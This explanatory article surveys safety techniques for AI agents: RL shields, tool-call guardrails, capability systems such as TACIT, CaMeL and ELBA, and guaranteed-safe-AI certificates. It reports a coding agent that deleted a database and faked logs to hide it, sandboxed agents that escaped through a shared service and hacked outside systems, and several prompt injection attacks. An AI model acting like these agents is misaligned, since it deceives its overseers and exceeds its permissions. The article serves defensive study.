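Every level from 1 to 10 has at least one safe action, so the program crosses out none of them. The shield forces the valve open at 1 and closed at 9 and 10, and leaves the choice to the learning agent at every other level. The level always stays on the list (this is the invariant), so the tank never overflows or runs dry.

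In this example, looking one step ahead is enough. Now suppose that, to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for three steps. A state now includes the valve's setting and how long it must stay that way. On the first pass, the program crosses out levels 9 and 10 when the valve must stay open for at least one more step, because the tank could overflow. On the second pass, it crosses out levels 7 and 8 when the valve must stay open for two more steps, because the level could rise to 9 or 10 with one step to go. Opening the valve at level 5 could lead to level 7 with two steps to go, so the shield forbids it. The shield allows the valve to open only at 4 litres or below, and to close only at 4 litres or above. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the valve to open at 8 litres, and the tank could overflow on the following step.

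Alshiekh and colleagues use a larger version of this example, with a tank of 100 litres. The game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent has to save energy when heating the water, but nobody has to model how energy use depends on the water level, because this doesn't affect whether the tank overflows. The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the safety rule and the simplified model, not on the size of the network that chooses the actions.

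A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace only unsafe choices. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training and doesn't know about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield forbid an action only if the environment, as modelled, could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next. This usually gives the agent more freedom than Simplex, whose safe region depends on what one particular trusted controller can do.

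### Shields with uncertain models

A strict shield does not allow even small risks. If the valve had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming open at each step, the tank could overflow from any level, and the program would cross out every state. Researchers therefore also build probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the risk stays below a limit.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested shields in five simulated environments. Their shield starts with a list of each action's possible results but not their probabilities, which it estimates from what happens as the agent practises. It allows an action if the agent could then keep the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next 100 steps to at most 5 per cent. If no action is safe enough, it allows the safest one and any others whose risk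 is at most one percentage point higher.

In one environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting points near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the trained agent earned an average reward of 30.35 but fell in on 99.2 per cent of runs. With a shield given the true probabilities, it fell in on 4.5 per cent of runs and earned 19.86. The learned shield was about as safe, at 3.9 per cent, but the agent's reward fell to 8.27. In an aircraft collision-avoidance environment, 8.3 per cent of runs were unsafe even with the learned shield. The other aircraft moved at random, so the shield needed more data to estimate the risks and usually had to fall back on the safest action it could find.

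Another environment has two roads, and the agent follows whichever it chooses for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other earns more but has a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. The researchers varied how far ahead the shield looked:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
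| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, it let the agent take the dangerous road, and by the time it could detect the danger, the agent had no safer option. Looking further ahead is safer but reduces the agent's reward, and in the gravity environment the agent gets almost none.

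Even when it looks far ahead, this shield can let risks add up, because it keeps no record of those the agent has already taken. If an agent takes 20 independent risks of 4 per cent each, every one is below the limit, but the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Suppose a 5 per cent risk remains in the budget, and an action leads to a safe place with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1. The shield can allow the action if the agent will have a budget of 0 in the safe place and at most 50 per cent in the dangerous one, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It forbids the action if the risk from the dangerous place would exceed 50 per cent even with the best choices.

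Their shield also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. If an agent tries an action ten times without an accident, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero, although an action with a true risk of 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of producing the same result. After those ten trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk runs from 0 to about 31 per cent, and a robust shield assumes the highest value in the interval. After 1,000 trials without an accident, that value falls to about 0.4 per cent.

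Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on media streaming, a grid world and the game Pacman. Their robust shields met the required safety level, but shields that used simple estimates often did not when data was limited. With few samples, the robust shields reduced the reward, and in one version of Pacman there was too little data to build a shield at all. Each test used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a low risk. Their proof is stronger evidence. It guarantees the safety level if the true probabilities lie within the estimated intervals.

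### Fixed rules for an AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent that answers emails or books flights has no simple model like the tank's. But it acts through tools, and ordinary code can check each tool call before carrying it out. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call this kind of check a symbolic guardrail in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They contrast these checks with guardrails that ask another language model whether an action looks safe, which make violations less likely but can't rule them out.

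An airline's agent might have a tool called cancel_ticket that checks, before cancelling a ticket, that it belongs to the customer and that the flight has not left. Hong and colleagues found that an existing benchmark for airline agents stated the rule against cancelling past flights only in the agent's instructions, so an agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken.

They first looked for rules precise enough to enforce. Of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, 61 per cent gave the agent no such rules, and 24 per cent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without saying what that means. The researchers then studied three sets of rules in detail:

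| Agent's task | Rules that fixed checks could enforce |
|---|---|
| Airline and other customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Checking actions before they take effect could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 per cent. For 88 of the 93, simple measures were enough, such as checking a tool's inputs or asking the user to confirm. Language models generated the medical rules because the original benchmark had none, so these rules may differ from the ones a hospital would choose.

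The remaining rules mostly concerned what the agent says or how it interprets people. They included staying neutral, not making up facts, and not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A fixed check could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would turn away customers who ask for their money back in other words.

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with the rules in their instructions, with and without the checks:

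| Task and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Without the checks, simulated users who tried to manipulate the medical agent into breaking a rule succeeded in 62 per cent of runs. With them, the agent could not break the rules they covered, because the tools reject every call that would. This guarantee comes from the design rather than the experiment, and it holds only if the researchers wrote the checks correctly. The researchers also left out ten medical rules that needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

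In experiments, the checks did not reduce the agents' success at completing tasks in any of the tests, although the gains for the airline agents were small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that rejected calls help because the agent can learn from the error message what was wrong and try something else instead of finishing with a bad result. GPT-5 broke far fewer rules than GPT-4o, and newer models may do better still, but a company that must prevent every violation benefits from a check whichever model it uses.

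Checks can also prevent an agent from falsely reporting success. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a ban on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. They propose that the software around an agent should accept a task as complete only after getting evidence independent of the agent's word, such as the result of rerunning the tests. Schneider's theorem implies that a monitor can't make an agent finish its work, but a monitor can enforce "never mark a task as complete before the tests pass" because that is a safety property. Only two of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined had a documented check of this kind.

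### When checking actions is not enough

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes everything that can happen. Suppose the tank's valve can let in 3 litres per step, not the 2 in the model. The shield still allows the valve to open when the tank holds 8 litres, and the tank may then hold 11. Alshiekh and colleagues make this condition explicit in their game, where the system wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes. A designer can guard against such errors by including more possibilities in the model, but the shield will then forbid more actions.

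The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by 1 litre in either direction, a reading of 8 may mean 9, so a shield that uses only the current reading must close the valve at 8 and, for the same reason, open it at 2. With an error of up to 4 litres, a reading of 5 could mean anything from 1 to 9. Neither action is safe, because opening the valve might make the tank overflow and closing it might let the tank run dry. For an AI agent, the important facts may not be in any database. For example, a tool can check who owns a ticket, but not whether the person typing is the customer.

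Better information doesn't help if the system has no safe strategy. If the tank's valve had to keep each new setting for five steps, opening it even when the tank held only 1 litre could raise the level to 11, and the program would eventually cross out every state. The designer would then need a bigger tank or a faster valve. An AI agent can usually refuse to act, but refusing can sometimes do harm. If a check lets an agent cancel a passenger's flight and then blocks the new booking, the passenger has no flight. To prevent this, the check would have to confirm that the new booking is possible before allowing the cancellation, just as the shield checks later steps before it lets the valve open.

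Monitors can also conflict with each other. Schneider showed that monitors that only stop a program are easy to combine, because running them together enforces all their rules. But a system that must keep running needs at least one action that every monitor allows. If a second monitor required the tank's valve to be open at 9 litres, no action at that level would satisfy both monitors, even though each would allow one on its own.

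Hong and colleagues mention a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. If a tool checks each refund separately, an agent can pay out $500 without approval by making ten refunds of $50. The tool can prevent this by keeping a running total for each customer, but only if someone thought of the problem. The total would also miss refunds that the agent makes through another system.

Checks on tool calls work best for agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools, since the designers can list every way such an agent can act. An agent that can run any command could bypass the refund tool and change the customer's balance directly in the database. In Hong and colleagues' review, all five benchmarks with precise general rules were for agents with narrow jobs and few tools.

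## Giving an AI agent only the permissions its task needs

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which says that each part of a system should have only the permissions it needs for its task. Android applies this rule to phone apps by keeping each app out of other apps' private files, so a malicious game can't read them, whatever its code does. In the same way, an AI agent with no access to a customer database can't edit it to get around the checks on a refund tool.

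AI agents need limited permissions because they can receive instructions from strangers. A language model reads the user's request and the emails, files and web pages it works with as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in that material, and the model may obey it as if the user had written it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of their latest emails, one of which contains an instruction to delete every email.

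### The model as an untrusted component

Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways past the training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, argues that designers should treat the model the way an operating system treats any program, as something that might attempt anything. Security should depend on a trusted base outside the model, including a written policy and a reference monitor that permits or refuses each action according to that policy. The monitor blocks a forbidden action whether it comes from an injection, a mistake or a bad goal.

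The paper takes five principles from older work on computer security:

- Least privilege.
- Tamper resistance: the untrusted part can't alter the trusted base, for example by rewriting the policy.
- Complete mediation: every request goes through the monitor, and there is no way round it.
- Secure information flow: secret data doesn't reach places the policy excludes, even through a series of permitted steps.
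- Allowance for human error: the design takes into account that people misread prompts and choose bad settings.

The researchers applied these principles to eleven published attacks on real agents and found that all eleven violated secure information flow. In one, an untrusted document could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings, including the list of commands it could run without asking. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one that tests network connections, so an injected instruction could leak passwords through it.

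The researchers chose these attacks and explained them afterwards, so the analysis doesn't show what share of future attacks the principles would stop. For most of the eleven attacks, they also accept that their proposed defence is incomplete or hard to build. One reason is that the right permissions depend on the task, which users describe in ordinary language.

Some critics expect capable agents to break out of any such system. In an incident that OpenAI described in 2026, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software to communicate with each other and reach the open internet. They then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, but OpenAI had disabled some of the models' own safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to the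 shared service, which made internet requests for the agents that they couldn't make directly. The sandboxes therefore lacked complete mediation. Containment may still be possible, but designers have to find every indirect route, and large general-purpose services have many.

### Capabilities and information flow

One way to implement least privilege is to keep a list of what each program may do and check it whenever the program refers to a file by name. Another is to use capabilities, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. In an object-capability language, these tokens are ordinary values that one piece of code can pass to another, and code can't use the network unless it receives the token for it.

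*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives agents tokens for folders. An agent with the token for a project folder can derive a token for one file in it and pass that to a helper, but it can't derive a token for anything outside the folder. The function that reads files accepts only tokens, so the agent can't read a password file by typing its name.

Capabilities control what an agent can reach, but some agents need both private files and the internet. Information-flow control limits what may pass from one to the other. The system labels data, for example as confidential, gives the same label to everything computed from it, and blocks labelled data from going anywhere the label doesn't allow. The strictest version, called noninterference, requires that the secret have no effect on what outsiders see. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol,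 2026) points out that this would forbid a calendar assistant from telling anyone when its user is free, so useful agents need exceptions.

Language models make labels hard to track. If a model reads ten documents, any sentence it writes could draw on any of them, so to be safe the sentence must carry the labels of all ten. After a few steps, nearly everything carries every label and the agent can hardly send anything, a problem researchers call label explosion.

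### Summarising confidential contracts with TACIT

An agent can avoid this problem if its model never sees the secret. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT that works this way. The agent writes short programs in a restricted form of the language Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT runs a program only if the compiler accepts it.

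In their main example, a user wants to know what has changed in a set of confidential contracts. The agent's model runs on another company's servers, so it must not see the contracts, and nothing written in them should influence what the agent does. In simplified form, the agent might write:

```
old     = readClassified("contract-2025.txt")
new     = readClassified("contract-2026.txt")
changes = old.aggregate(new).map((a, b) => diff(a, b))
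summary = changes.map(text => summarize(text))
print(summary)
```

The first two lines return each contract inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can pass the wrapper around, but it has no operation that takes the text out. On the third line, `aggregate` puts both contracts in one wrapper, and `map` applies a function that lists their differences and wraps the result. The fourth line sends that list to a second model that the user trusts, which might run on the user's own computer. This model has no tools and must not keep what it reads for later requests. Its summary is wrapped too. When the program prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

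The function inside `map` does handle the plain text, so a malicious agent might try to make it send the text somewhere. To prevent this, `map` accepts only pure functions, which compute a result and have no side effects such as writing a file or contacting a server. The compiler checks this by recording in each function's type which capabilities the function can use:

| Function given to `map` | Capabilities in its type | Compiler |
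|---|---|---|
| `text => length(text)` | none | accepts |
| `text => file.write(text)` | `file` | rejects |
| `text => log(text)`, where `log` writes to `file` | `file` | rejects |

The last function doesn't mention the file, but it uses `log`, whose type mentions it. Like other sound checkers, the compiler can reject harmless code, because it may list a capability that the function never uses in practice.

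The wrapper also stops the agent from leaking a secret through its choice of actions. Suppose the agent tries to email one address if a contract mentions a merger and another address if it doesn't. The program can test for this only inside `map`, which returns a wrapped yes or no. Code outside the wrapper can't read that result, so it can't choose an address based on it.

Other permissions are temporary. For example, a program that needs a folder requests access for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to return something from the block that could still use the folder. The restricted language also leaves out features that could hide the use of a capability, such as unchecked conversions between types. Error messages could also reveal secrets, so TACIT hides any errors that arise inside a wrapper.

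### Leaks and task success in tests

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project that contained passwords, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, which gave 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them. Each model went through all 131 trials with the wrapper and again without it:

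| Model | No leak with the wrapper | No leak without it | Ordinary tasks completed with the wrapper | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Both of Claude's leaks involved a false claim of authority. Claude completed fewer tasks without the wrapper, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. The researchers think their limits on time and turns also contributed.

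Zero leaks in 131 trials would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 2 per cent, so the tests alone are modest evidence. The stronger evidence is that the compiler rejects programs that could leak, whichever model wrote them. Researchers have proved the underlying type system sound, with machine-checked proofs, but nobody has yet proved that the restricted language as a whole has the properties TACIT relies on.

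The researchers also measured whether writing Scala makes agents less capable. The benchmark tau2-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems to fix:

| Model and test | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shop | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
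| MiniMax M2.5, shop | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, shop | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

On SWE-bench Lite, the difference is five problems. In the customer service tests, the compiler rejected between 0.32 and 7.93 per cent of programs, depending on the model and the task, and those usually needed only one or two more attempts. Compiling took less than a second.

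These results show that models can write typed programs about as well as they call tools. They provide little evidence about how much keeping data secret affects performance, because the functions in the customer service tests return ordinary, unwrapped data.

A further test used AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of prompt injections in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. Across 1,926 trials with two models, AgentDojo counted one successful attack. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the answer contained the other hotel's name. The answer followed TACIT's policy, which allows public reviews to reach the user.

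### What the compiler does not prevent

TACIT doesn't stop an agent from giving wrong answers. The summarising model could misinterpret a contract, or follow an instruction in the contract to leave out a price rise. The text would stay secret, but the user would get a misleading summary.

Types can rule out some narrow kinds of wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues built an agent that writes bibliographies and can save only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In 100 tasks it wrote 925 citations with no invented details, while an ordinary agent got details wrong in 19 of its 1,002. The restricted agent could still choose irrelevant papers.

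Secrets can also leak through a program's running time. An agent could give `map` a function that runs longer if the first bit of a secret key is 1, then measure how long the program takes. The compiler accepts such a function because it doesn't track running time.

If an agent has permission to run an outside program, the compiler can't control what that program does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands. The attack on Claude Code through a network test shows how easily people can misjudge which commands are safe.

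TACIT's trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the system that runs the programs, the second model and TACIT's own library. Programmers can mark library code as safe when it uses forbidden features in a harmless way, for example to store results it would otherwise recompute. The compiler accepts these markings without checking them. If someone marked as safe a function that saved its input to a public file, an agent could use it inside `map` to leak a contract.

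An agent can also do harm with permissions it properly holds. An agent allowed to edit a report can fill it with nonsense, and one allowed to cancel bookings can cancel the wrong one. TACIT's agent reads ordinary web pages and emails directly, so a prompt injection can still cause it to do this kind of harm.

### Separating planning from untrusted text

One way to stop untrusted text from controlling an agent is to remove the agent's dangerous tools before or while it first reads such text. If the tools were removed later, an injected instruction could use them first. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that, with this rule, injected instructions reveal nothing more than the task could reveal, provided the agent never gets the tools back. The theorem covers agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, injections that each trigger a single action, and attackers who see the agent's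 messages but not their timing. The rule doesn't suit an agent that has to answer an email after reading it.

Willison proposed splitting the task between two models so that the agent can keep its tools. One model plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. The other processes that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planning model sends the controller three instructions in order: fetch the email and store it as VAR1, have the reading model summarise VAR1 and store the result as VAR2, and show VAR2 to the user. The planning model has access only to the names VAR1 and VAR2, so nothing written in the email can change the plan.

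The reading model can safely give the planner an answer from a fixed list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an agent that looks for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the agent to email it there, but it can't make the agent send other files.

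When the answer is free text, an injection can still corrupt it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient but can rewrite the message. If the agent had to look up the recipient's address in an untrusted document, an injection could change the recipient too.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this weakness. Its planning model writes a program in a subset of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it. A policy could, for example, block sending a private file to an address that came from a web page.

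Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with published CaMeL results on AgentDojo and described the two systems' task success as comparable, but some gaps were large. With one model, TACIT completed 53 per cent of office tasks and CaMeL 81 per cent. With the other, TACIT completed 64 per cent of travel tasks and CaMeL 1 per cent.

Fixed plans work poorly when the right plan depends on what the agent reads. A user might ask an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, and no model can plan that task without reading the email. *Trident* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks of such tasks, most existing defences either miss attacks or block the tasks.

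### The cost in completed tasks

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, lets an agent change its plan as it reads. Like TACIT, ELBA makes the agent write typed programs, though in Haskell. When part of the agent reads untrusted data, that part's permissions fall to those of the data's source. A helper agent that has read a stranger's web page can still use tools, but only to do what the stranger would be allowed to do.

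They tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All four models resisted every standard attack even without the rules, so the researchers simulated the worst case, in which any helper that reads an injection does exactly what it demands. Each configuration had 735 trials:

| Model | Attacks resisted without the rules | Attacks resisted with them | Tasks completed without the rules | Tasks completed with them |
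|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The rules stopped every attack, but they also blocked legitimate actions, which reduced the number of completed tasks by a third or more. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's drop in completed tasks as modest, citing earlier AgentDojo results. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, however, CaMeL completed only 4 to 6 of the 21 Slack tasks with its rules on, compared with 13 to 17 without them. ELBA completed 8 to 10 with its rules on, but took about three times as long as CaMeL.

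Whether the restrictions are worth the lost tasks depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do. For an agent that handles medical records, refusing half its tasks may be better than a single leak. A company could let the agent carry out actions that pass the rules and ask a person about the rest, so it could complete some tasks it would otherwise refuse.

### Approval prompts and sandboxes

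Many agents instead ask the user to approve each risky action. Willison expects users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The requests can also be hard to judge, since a coding agent may ask the user to approve a long line of joined commands. Rules that approve commands by matching their text can also fail. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug that made Claude Code check only the first of several joined commands against the list of forbidden ones.

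The scope of the user's approval also matters. Dongol describes an agent that shows its user a reply and then gets permission to send one message. An injected instruction can make the agent use this permission first to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. If the user approves the exact text instead, the agent can send nothing else. Someone who can time the messages might still learn whether the private data is identical to the reply.

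A sandbox sets limits on an agent in advance, so the agent needs to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox for its coding agent has to restrict both files and network connections, because an agent with unrestricted access to either could get round the other limit or leak files. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 per cent.

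An ordinary sandbox does not track what an agent does with data it is allowed to read. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with network access can leak such data, and that the files it reads still go to the company that runs the model. In the contracts example, if an ordinary agent were allowed to read the contracts and contact its model, it could send the contracts to the model without breaking the sandbox's rules. TACIT's wrapper prevents this. A sandbox can limit the outside programs that TACIT's compiler can't check, so Odersky and colleagues recommend using both.

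A sandbox is easier to set up than TACIT. TACIT's reusable library is about 1,000 lines of Scala and needs a programmer who understands the language's experimental capability tracking. Each new kind of work, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more lines, which is about as long as the tool descriptions they replace. Someone also has to mark the secret files, because TACIT returns the contents of an unmarked file as ordinary text.

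Someone or something also has to set the permissions for each task. A user who asks an agent to arrange a trip hasn't said which accounts it may open or how much it may spend. A model could turn the request into a precise policy, but nobody has a reliable way to prove that the policy matches what the user meant. If the model grants too much, the monitor will enforce limits that are too loose. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write their own restrictions, with a person reviewing them before the agent starts work.

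## Guarantees about effects in the world

An AI agent can do harm with permissions it is supposed to have, and a program can meet its specification and still hurt someone. A proof that rules out such harm has to cover what happens after the system acts. Such a proof is possible for a shield that controls a water tank, because a short table describes everything that matters about the tank. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that balance power grids, drive cars or give medical advice.

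### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named this goal and described a common framework for it. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable;
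- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Other people can check the certificate without trusting the developer. The AI system can be a network that nobody understands, because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide such a guarantee. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is probably low, but only under the same conditions. If people later drive more aggressively around such cars, the result no longer applies. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent per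 decade.

The framework covers many methods, some much stronger than others. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A group of people judges safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
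| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
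| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, directed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a measure of what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

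The scales have different lengths, so a 5 is the top grade for a world model but in the middle of the scale for a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier graded at least 8. They consider 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a small program can check a proof that is too long for a person to read.

A world model of grade 5 suits only some specifications. For example, a proof that a program never outputs a dose above 50 milligrams doesn't depend on how the drug affects the body, so it can't show that 50 milligrams is safe, which requires a model of the patient.

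### What a certificate says and assumes

Suppose a drone starts 5 metres from a wall, and the specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance that it ever hits the wall. In the world model, the drone moves 1 metre every second, towards the wall with probability ¼ and away from it with probability ¾. The drone may fly forever, so the verifier can't examine every possible flight, but it can look for a formula that gives each distance a danger score. Here the score at *d* metres is (⅓)ᵈ.

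The checker confirms that the score is never negative, that it is 1 at the wall, and that at every other distance the average score after the next step is no higher than the present score:

```
1/4 * (1/3)^(d-1)  +  3/4 * (1/3)^(d+1)  =  (1/3)^d
```

If the drone hits the wall with probability *p*, those flights alone contribute *p* to the average score. The average can't rise above its starting value of (⅓)⁵, so *p* is at most 1/243, or about 0.41 per cent, however long the drone flies. The formula for the score is the certificate. It may be hard to find, but checking it takes one line of algebra. Mathematicians call this kind of score a supermartingale.

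The certificate depends on the numbers in the model. If gusts actually push the drone towards the wall with probability 0.3, its chance of hitting the wall is (3/7)⁵, or 1.4 per cent. The algebra is still correct, but the drone no longer meets the specification. A careful designer could assume only that the probability is at most 0.3. The score (3/7)ᵈ works for every such wind, and its certificate shows that the drone has to start at least 6 metres from the wall.

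A model may also be wrong in ways that nobody has listed. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model fails is at most *ε* at each step, then something proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and about 37 per cent for 1,000.

They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Monitors should also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a trusted backup should take over if the two disagree, as in Simplex. Someone still has to estimate *ε* without help from the proof.

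### Choosing between several world models

Often several models fit the evidence. Suppose we have three, with weights that represent how likely each is to be right, and each gives a probability that some action will do harm:

| Model | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The weighted risk is the sum of the last column, 0.0068, so the action is allowed under a limit of 1 per cent. But if model C is right, the action has a 0.5 probability of causing harm, so a guard that uses the worst case would block it.

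*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the models to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote may overrule that member. Always following the most pessimistic member is safe, but it means a member with an absurd theory can block everything. The paper looks for rules under which the committee listens to pessimists only if their theories are plausible enough.

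One rule selects the model with the largest product of weight and harm probability, then uses that model's harm probability as the bound. Here it selects C, so the bound is 0.5 and the guard blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds this bound. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. It also requires the observations to be independent samples from a fixed source, which they usually aren't if an agent keeps learning and changing its behaviour.

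Another rule avoids this requirement by making a shortlist. It sorts the models from highest to lowest weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. B's share of that combined weight is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and C's is 0.01. The bound is the highest harm probability given by any model on the shortlist.

The theorem guarantees that the right model always stays on the shortlist with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that *α* is less than *δ* times the weight the right model had before any evidence. If our three models started with equal weights, the results are:

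| *α* | Shortlist | Bound on harm | With a 1% limit | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.001 | allowed | just under 40% |
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.01 | allowed | just under 85% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C | 0.5 | blocked | just under 97% |

Anyone who wants at least 97 per cent confidence has to keep C on the shortlist and block the action. More evidence could change this. Suppose we safely observe something that is ten times less likely under C than under A or B. The weight of C then falls to about 0.001. Even with *α* at 0.01, C drops off the shortlist, the bound falls to 0.01, and the guard allows the action.

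Unlike the shields described earlier, this method can be used without knowing which model is right. But the theorem's guarantee applies only if one of the included models is right.

### Testing the cautious guards

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simple game. An agent chooses one of ten actions on each of up to 25 turns. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average rewards, so there are 1,024 possible models. The rewards also vary at random, and the game ends in an explosion if one exceeds a threshold. The agent's pursuit of high rewards can therefore conflict with safety, just as a company's pursuit of profit can.

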